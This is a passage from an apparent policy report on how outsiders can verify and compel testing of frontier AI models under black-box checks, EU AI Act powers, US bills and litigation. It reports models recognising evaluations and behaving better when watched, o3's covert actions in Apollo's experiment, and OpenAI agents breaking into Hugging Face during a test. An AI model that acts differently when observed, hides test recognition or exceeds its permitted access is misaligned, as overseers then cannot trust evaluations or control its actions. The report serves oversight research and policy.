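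When a provider replaced 10% of its answers, the test detected this with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% at each of 26 honest endpoints. In the same comparison, two older tests detected nothing. One was Gao and colleagues' test, and the other, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, ranks each API answer among about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. The researchers, who work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tuned the older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings as their own test, which greatly reduced the older tests' power. The comparison is fair for an evaluator who doesn't know the provider's settings.

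When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, their test caught it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. This failure matters a great deal for safety because successive releases can write very similar prose and still differ in how they handle a dangerous request.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of model substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of changes in reasoning effort, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. Flagging a change in reasoning effort is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know whether the model is genuine, but it is useful to a safety evaluator because a model that reasons less may look less capable than it is.

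All of these methods need a trusted reference, and an evaluator who lacks the developer's consent may not have one. Mei and colleagues need the claimed model's weights. Miao and colleagues can test closed models, but they use the developer's own API as the reference. Their test can catch a reseller that passes off a cheap model as GPT-6 Sol, but it can't show whether OpenAI itself is serving the model that its safety documents describe. Anyone who tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's servers before the weights were released had the same problem.

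An evaluator can compare the developer's service with itself. Gao and colleagues suggest using an API's earlier answers as the reference to check whether it has changed. The same approach would work for comparing two regions or two customers' accounts. It can't show which model is the "right" one, but it can detect a change between the day of the test and the day of publication, which is useful to know about. Users of a chat app can check less because they can't hold the settings constant or see the logs. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) therefore looks for evidence in the summaries of a model's reasoning that these apps display.

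Providers could settle the question by publishing the probabilities behind each token, which are much harder to fake than a writing style, although the evaluator would still need a reference copy of the model. They could also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can prove which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load, but they tested a small model on a single chip, so the reduction could be different for a frontier model. Both solutions require the provider's cooperation, so neither helps when the provider refuses.

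### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose an evaluator is confident about the model's identity, sends it 300 harmful requests, and sees it refuse all of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

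(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials the bound is 1%, so the test can't rule out one failure in every hundred requests. At that rate, a million such requests would produce 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and an ordinary customer account may reach its usage limits long before that.

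The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator writes 30 requests and sends each one ten times, the 300 answers contain much less information than answers to 300 different requests would. In the worst case, where the model always treats a given request the same way, the evaluator effectively has only 30 trials and the bound rises to about 10%.

Even a correct bound covers only the version and conditions tested. A new version needs its own trials, and a new system prompt, another language or a tool that lets the model act on its answers might need them too. The bound does cover secret routing, provided that the evaluator's requests go to the same mixture of models as everybody else's. If the provider sends the evaluator to its safest model and a tenth of the public to an unsafe one, 300 clean trials give no information about the unsafe one. The bound also doesn't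 apply to a determined attacker, who keeps looking for a request that works instead of picking requests at random.

### Announced and unannounced tests

The simplest protection against special treatment is not to tell the provider about the test. While auditing resellers of AI models for *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) didn't contact the resellers because doing so could have changed how the services behaved.

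Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed a fingerprint check and three more differed substantially from the official models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. They also warn that an endpoint that passes at one time may fail later. An evaluator who buys access from such a reseller to hide from the developer would not know which model was answering, so it's better to open an ordinary account with the developer.

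Announced tests are still the better guide to what a model could do, because developers can give evaluators extra access that anonymous customers don't get. An evaluator who can test both openly and anonymously should run a fingerprint test on both accounts, which would cost almost nothing at Miao and colleagues' prices. The developer should be able to explain any mismatch, though it wouldn't prove favouritism, since the developer may have agreed to different settings for the evaluator. Unusual requests can also reveal that an anonymous customer is an evaluator.

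Anonymity also doesn't prevent the model from recognising a test, because frontier models can often tell from the content of a task. Some behave better when they do. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. What a model says about its situation is therefore becoming a less reliable sign of whether it has recognised a test.

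Test recognition weakens the evidence from clean trials. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 60 of the 300 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5%. If the model recognises every test, there is no useful bound. These figures are for the worst case, since recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. But an outsider who sees only the answers can't measure how far the real case is from the worst one.

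### When a claim needs white-box access

Researchers were arguing that black-box tests are not enough before evaluation awareness became a pressing problem. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued that behaviour alone gives an evaluator little general understanding of a system and can produce unreliable results. They argued that access to the internals lets an evaluator search for failures more efficiently and check whether a model does the right thing for the right reason. A model that has learned to avoid harm and one that has recognised a test may both refuse a request, but only the first can be relied on after release.

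Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that a model's behaviour depends on where and how a company deploys it, and no outsider can test every setting. They say that examining the model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities whatever the setting. That is optimistic, because the techniques for interpreting internals are still developing and can also miss harmful capabilities.

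The strongest evidence comes from *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When it removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning. A black-box test would still have found the covert behaviour in this case, but it would have understated how common it was.

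Other models may recognize a test without saying so in their reasoning. Apollo cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model. The study found signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. An outsider without access to that activity would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, and versions with weaker safeguards, and to be able to train the model further. It also wants them to have any tool the developer has for suppressing evaluation awareness in its own tests. Apollo tests models for the major developers and would benefit from these changes, but the o3 experiment supports its main point that a model's answers alone aren't enough to show that it isn't deceiving its evaluators or hiding a capability.

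Even with white-box access, evaluators need proof that the weights they test are the ones in use, because a developer could give them complete access to one set of weights and serve another to the public. A trusted chip that confirms which weights are running could provide that proof, for example.

Black-box tests are much better at establishing that something went wrong. If a developer's official service gives detailed help with a cyberattack, the service is unsafe in that respect, regardless of which model wrote the answer or whether it detected signs of a test. The evaluator needs only a careful record of the date, account, settings and full exchange, not a reference copy or a large sample. Black-box tests can also show that a service has changed between two dates, that two customers are getting different answers, or that the failure rate in a defined kind of ordinary use is probably below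 a stated level. The last claim needs the most caution because it assumes that the provider and the model both treated the evaluator like any other user.

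## Compelled access in the European Union

If a developer won't let outsiders examine a hosted model's internals, only a government can order it to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had this power since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the duties these powers enforce. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Publishing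 a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from the Article 55 duties, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 pointed out.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models already on the market on that date, full enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

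### Asking for Mythos Preview without powers

By May 2026, before enforcement began, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview but still had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mythos had started that spring's debate about AI and cybersecurity, and Anthropic had limited it to selected technology and security companies. Among European authorities, only the UK AISI had tested it directly. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative.

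It isn't clear that Anthropic ever refused the Commission access. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested it, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. The Commission also hadn't decided which of its departments and agencies would use OpenAI's model, and Regnier gave no details of how they would keep it secure. A developer with a dangerous model had some reason to hesitate. But the Commission had no way to impose a deadline on Anthropic or penalise it for refusing.

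### Requests for information

The Commission's mildest formal power, under Article 91, is to ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. The AI Office may talk to the provider before the Commission sends a request.

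Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline, for which the Act fixes no standard period. The detailed procedure is in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider can still cause delay by asking for more time before the deadline passes, but it must give reasons. The Commission decides whether those reasons are good enough and must consider whether an extension would harm its investigation.

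A developer's written answers are its own account of itself, so the Commission needs other evidence to check them. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Tips from either group could help the Office ask for the right documents and notice when they are missing.

The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The title matters because elsewhere in the Act, the recipient of a simple request doesn't have to reply. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can send either a simple request or a formal decision when it supervises certain AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots rather than the models underneath. The Commission can fine a company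 for a false or misleading reply to either, and for an incomplete reply to a formal decision.

Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and the implementing regulation doesn't add one. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine it for failing to comply with a request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A model provider must therefore answer a simple request, even if the Commission hasn't issued a formal decision.

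Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, after which the company risks a fine. The Act doesn't require a second request, but sending one that warns about fines for not answering could stop the company from arguing that it was never warned. The first request may not have included that warning, because Article 91 requires a request to mention only the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

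### Access to the model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so if the information it gathered under Article 91 isn't enough to judge whether the provider is complying. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk in the EU, especially after a formal alert from the scientific panel. For a systemic-risk investigation, the Commission doesn't have to show that it asked for documents first.

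A formal decision is necessary here. The implementing regulation has the Commission order access through a decision that specifies the tools, components, conditions and deadline. Article 92 itself mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means", but the regulation contains a much longer list. The Commission can demand:

- the model's weights
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
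- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

This would be at least as deep as AL3, the highest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. The developer also can't impose technical limits that seriously impede the work, and the Commission can require a minimum speed and capacity. If necessary for confidentiality, the Commission can make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

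Such access would solve several problems that outside testers face. Evaluators who can examine the hosting infrastructure could check that they are testing the same weights that serve the public. With logging turned off, they could use unpublished questions without showing them to the developer. They could also look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The provider can object that an expert isn't qualified or independent, but it can't veto the appointment. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models, such as Apollo Research and METR, which have agreements with OpenAI. The rule doesn't automatically disqualify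 them, but another developer could cite those agreements in an objection.

Article 92 contains no express right to enter a developer's offices or interview its staff. According to Mondaq, the AI Office does have those powers over the AI systems it supervises, including those made by the developer of the underlying model. The AI Office might therefore be able to question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT as a product, but not about the model inside it. For an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission could use Article 91 to demand logs and transcripts, but it would have to know what to ask for.

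If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it. Article 92 doesn't give officials any means of taking the weights themselves.

### Fines and orders to withdraw a model

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any provider with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks one of the Act's main rules, ignores a request for information or refuses to give access to its model.

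Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a usual maximum of ten years.

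Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", which accumulate daily until a company complies, but it contains no separate power to impose them on model providers. If the Commission can't impose them, it may have to issue a new request and another fine each time a company refuses.

The Commission can also act against the model's place on the market. Article 93 lets it "request" three kinds of measure, and Article 101 makes ignoring such a request grounds for a fine:

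- The provider must comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties on documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU.
- The provider must reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
- The provider must restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that blocks an evaluation may therefore also prevent the Commission from ordering it to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can still order a withdrawal without an evaluation whenever it considers one necessary and appropriate. The provider may be able to avoid an order to reduce a systemic risk by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

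The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Refusing to give access would arguably break the Act, so a refusal could itself serve as the preliminary evidence. The Commission would still need evidence of an urgent risk, which is hard to collect about a model it hasn't been able to examine.

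A withdrawal order would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Its effect on a hosted model would depend on how much the developer wants to stay in the European market.

### Models that stay inside the company

These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It is less clear whether they cover models that a developer uses only internally or never offers in Europe.

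The narrow interpretation rests on the Act's scope. Article 2 covers providers that place models on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties for models should not apply to a provider's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. On this interpretation, an American laboratory could keep its strongest model for its own researchers and have no obligations to the Commission for that model.

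The broader interpretation begins with duties that apply before release. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's life cycle. Stan goes further, claiming that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention release, so it neither confirms nor rules out that claim.

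The exception for internal use may also be narrower than it looks. A model that a company uses internally to write much of the code for its commercial products may be essential to those products. And OpenAI's agents arguably affected other people's rights when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Both arguments are plausible, but they rely on a recital, which helps courts interpret the law and isn't itself a binding rule.

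The European Commission's case looks strongest for a model that a developer is preparing to release in Europe. It is weaker for a model that will always stay internal, and weakest if the developer also doesn't use that model to serve European customers. The Commission's *General FAQ* refers companies to guidelines on when they are placing a model on the market, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

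Mythos Preview would have been a difficult case even with the new powers. If any of Anthropic's selected partners received it commercially in the EU, the Commission could have argued that the model was on the market. If none did, Anthropic would have had a serious argument against an order for access.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in the last week of August 2026. The best date for the first requests is Monday 24 August, which Mätzler gives. Euractiv reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted. The Commission may also have sent the requests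 in batches.

One set of requests was about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor the models' use after release. It also wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The Commission was therefore using a compulsory power to find out how well the voluntary system works. *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, published by TVN24, reports that the Commission also sent the companies guidance on conducting external evaluations.

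The other set, about copyright and training data, went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Before August these companies could ignore the Commission with little consequence, but now ignoring it had led to a formal request backed by a possible fine.

Accounts of the number of recipients also differ. Euractiv and Mondaq reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, but according to Boursorama, the Commission said on 1 September that the total for both subjects was more than 30. Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies had received the safety requests and about 20 the copyright ones. Her figures fit the Commission's total, so Euractiv and Mondaq probably mistook that total for the number of copyright recipients.

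The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients, but on 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She had told Euractiv in August that some providers didn't get a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Whether a provider received a request is therefore not evidence of whether it did anything wrong.

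By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48. This suggests most or all of the recipients had answered, including at least some of the Chinese ones. Arab48 didn't describe the replies or mention any findings against a company.

### Whether the Commission has compelled an evaluation

No public source up to mid-October 2026 shows that the Commission had carried out a compelled evaluation under Article 92. It could have done so quietly, since Article 92 doesn't require it to announce an evaluation or publish the results. But it was still reading the replies to its first requests, and it can order an evaluation to check compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It also says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

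The Commission is preparing to test models itself. In September, etailment reported, citing the German technology site Heise, that the Commission was building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models. The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but it didn't name the models. With a secure facility, the Commission could also give developers a better answer about the safety of their weights than Regnier could in May.

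Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its testing and other work. But the access that the Commission can now order produces far more material than a small team can examine, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. The Commission should rehearse a full evaluation with a willing developer before it has to impose one.

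## Compelled access in the United States

As of early December 2026, American officials had no equivalent of Article 92, because no federal statute let them order a developer to open a frontier model for testing. The government relied on a voluntary framework and a signed accord, while members of Congress proposed bills to make testing compulsory.

### The executive order and the accord

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a framework for early access. Under it, developers may let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. By its own terms, the order doesn't authorise mandatory licences, preclearance or permits. An executive order can't impose new duties on a private company unless Congress has given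 the president that power, so a developer that declines to give access breaks no law.

The practical risk is harder to judge, because the government has other powers it could use against an uncooperative company. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that around the end of June the government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, ending a standoff. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Whatever the reasons for those measures, another developer deciding whether to grant early access would probably remember them. In *Transformer*'s weekly briefing, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim treats the administration's current approach as a de facto licensing system.

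The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, who has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

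On 3 December the White House announced dates for parts of the accord. Its statement said that the companies had "agreed" to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. *Transformer* described the 31 December date in stronger terms, as a deadline that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had set for developers to hire outside safety auditors.

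A signatory that misses the December deadline would embarrass itself and annoy the White House, but it would face no fine under the accord. Companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft, have no deadline. The only legal risk comes from consumer law, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat it as deceptive if a company falsely told the public that it had hired an auditor. An auditor hired by the developer has only the access its contract provides, so a company can meet the deadline and still refuse most of what an evaluator would want.

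### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would replace these promises with law. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to news releases carried by Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

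| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators | Independent verification organisations |
| Form of access | Audits, including of AI systems that help build their successors | Evaluators work inside the company and test models before internal or external use | Assessment before release |
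| What refusal could cost | $1 million per violation in the June draft that preceded it | Civil penalties and a blocked release | No approval, so no release |
| Who can block a model | The government | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval |

Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE as the strongest of the three, partly because government staff would do the testing themselves. The bill would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be outside the European Commission's powers. A law that controls only releases, as MONITOR's licences do, leaves a developer free to run its most capable model on its own servers. This gap is serious because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside the company's own evaluation.

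Hashim considers another part of the bill more important. SAFE would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to their development, and keep a set level of human oversight. In his view, CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Outsiders would have to examine a company's training runs and its staff's work to tell whether it was obeying such a limit.

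The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Until then, the Secretary might have to decide whether to halt a model without any right to test it, relying on public tests, informants and whatever the developer chose to disclose.

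The power to block a model matters more than the fines. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft, known as the Great American AI Act, would have fined developers $1 million per violation. A leading developer might rather pay that than delay a launch, and the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is far higher. No developer could treat losing permission to release a model as a business expense. The July version of FRONTIER already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

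A law can also fail to cover the systems or incidents it was meant to address. The July FRONTIER Act applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That threshold applies whether or not the developer releases the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and charge a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out. The bill might therefore not have applied to that attack,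 which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

### Who should do the testing

Industry groups object to compulsory audits because auditors could expose trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice made this argument to the Washington Examiner about the June draft, which relied on auditors licensed by CAISI. The risk is real whether the auditor is public or private, but a law can punish leaks.

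The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that while there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases. CAISI's budget is small, so Congress would have to fund the evaluators as well as authorise them.

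The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate AI models before release. Developers would have to provide the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

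Deadlines like this protect developers from an agency that never decides. But they also reward a developer for handing over material slowly, unless the time limit starts only when the NSA has everything it asked for. METR and Redwood lost time at OpenAI because material arrived slowly, even though the company had invited them.

Anthropic has proposed an alternative with a smaller role for officials. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. It includes independent safety tests, embedded evaluators and risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, but independent evaluators would work inside the company, whereas SAFE would give that work to government staff.

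The outline usefully suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. But the outline's value as a check depends on who selects and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have already argued with outsiders over publication and access, so a bill should settle those points rather than leave them to contracts.

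None of these bills is close to becoming law. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Trump has opposed measures that might slow the industry.

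### What state laws require

State laws mostly compel disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, and the law gives the state no right to test the model.

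New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. The office can take action against a company that fails to report, but the Act doesn't provide for evaluators to enter the company and look for incidents that its staff missed.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028, the closest any of the three states comes to compelled inspection. The audits could show whether a developer follows its published framework, which none of OpenAI's four assessors will check. They will be less useful if auditors are allowed to see only the documents the developer selects.

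Two California proposals from 2025 deal with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be optional, but it would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. A developer that refused inspection would lose only that defence. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. This would help keep dishonest auditors out of the profession, but it wouldn't help honest auditors gain access to developers' systems.

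Congress could override much of this. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the block could cover all three states' frontier laws. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the act the best federal framework yet but thought its override of state laws made it worse than nothing. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state rules on audits. The three December proposals all leave stronger state laws in place, so Illinois' audits would probably continue under any of them.

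### Demands for documents

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission order companies to answer written questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, it asked how they tested for harm to children. If the Commission suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony.

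A company can resist these demands for a while, but it can't ignore them indefinitely. It can first ask the Commission to narrow or cancel a civil investigative demand. If it still refuses to comply, the Commission has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company normally risks contempt only if it disobeys the court. Ignoring a 6(b) order can also bring a daily penalty, but even adjusted for inflation, the penalty is only hundreds of dollars.

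Congressional committees can subpoena records and witnesses on any subject Congress could legislate on. Incoming Democratic committee leaders have promised investigations, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the party's oversight plans. Defying a subpoena can be a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to a president who prefers that AI companies police themselves. Congress can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but a lawsuit may take longer than a model stays on the market.

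These tools produce evidence that testing can't. Internal messages can show that a company knew about a dangerous result and released the model anyway, and logs can show what its AI agents have already done. But investigators learn much less from documents about capabilities that the company never looked for or tested poorly.

The FTC might demand a copy of a model's weights, arguing that they are an electronic file like any other. A court would ask whether the investigation needed them. If the FTC won, it would have to protect one of the company's most valuable assets and find the computers and staff to run the model. Even then, it might lack the software and tools that surround the model in the commercial product.

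### Testing under a court's supervision

Lawsuits are the clearest existing way to compel a test. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's documents, electronic data and physical property, and enter its premises. California's courts have a similar rule. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI may therefore let the state examine the company's systems as well as its emails, whether the case proceeds in state or federal court.

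California would still have to persuade a judge that its request is relevant to the claims and proportionate to the needs of the case. The committee that drafted the federal rule warned that it doesn't create a routine right to enter an opponent's computer systems. California would do best to request a defined test of the model version at issue, run by a neutral expert on OpenAI's servers. A judge would probably reject a request for a general search for dangerous capabilities unless the lawsuit was about those capabilities.

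Courts can compel extensive access in copyright cases. Lawyers for newspapers suing OpenAI searched its training data on computers the company set up for them. No evaluator mentioned so far has had comparable access to a closed developer's training data. In November 2025 a magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. But the plaintiffs needed a legal claim and years of litigation, and confidentiality orders can keep the results of such searches from the public.

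### When inspectors need a warrant

Any federal inspection law would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975 a workplace-safety inspector tried to enter the non-public part of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. He had no warrant and was not responding to a complaint, and the owner turned him away. Federal workplace-safety law let inspectors enter without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the Supreme Court held that such warrantless inspections were unconstitutional.

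The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. An inspector only has to present specific evidence of a violation or show that the business was selected under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The police, by contrast, would need evidence of a crime. A judge could therefore approve an inspection of an AI developer because a whistleblower had reported unrecorded incidents, or because the law required an inspection of every developer before each major release.

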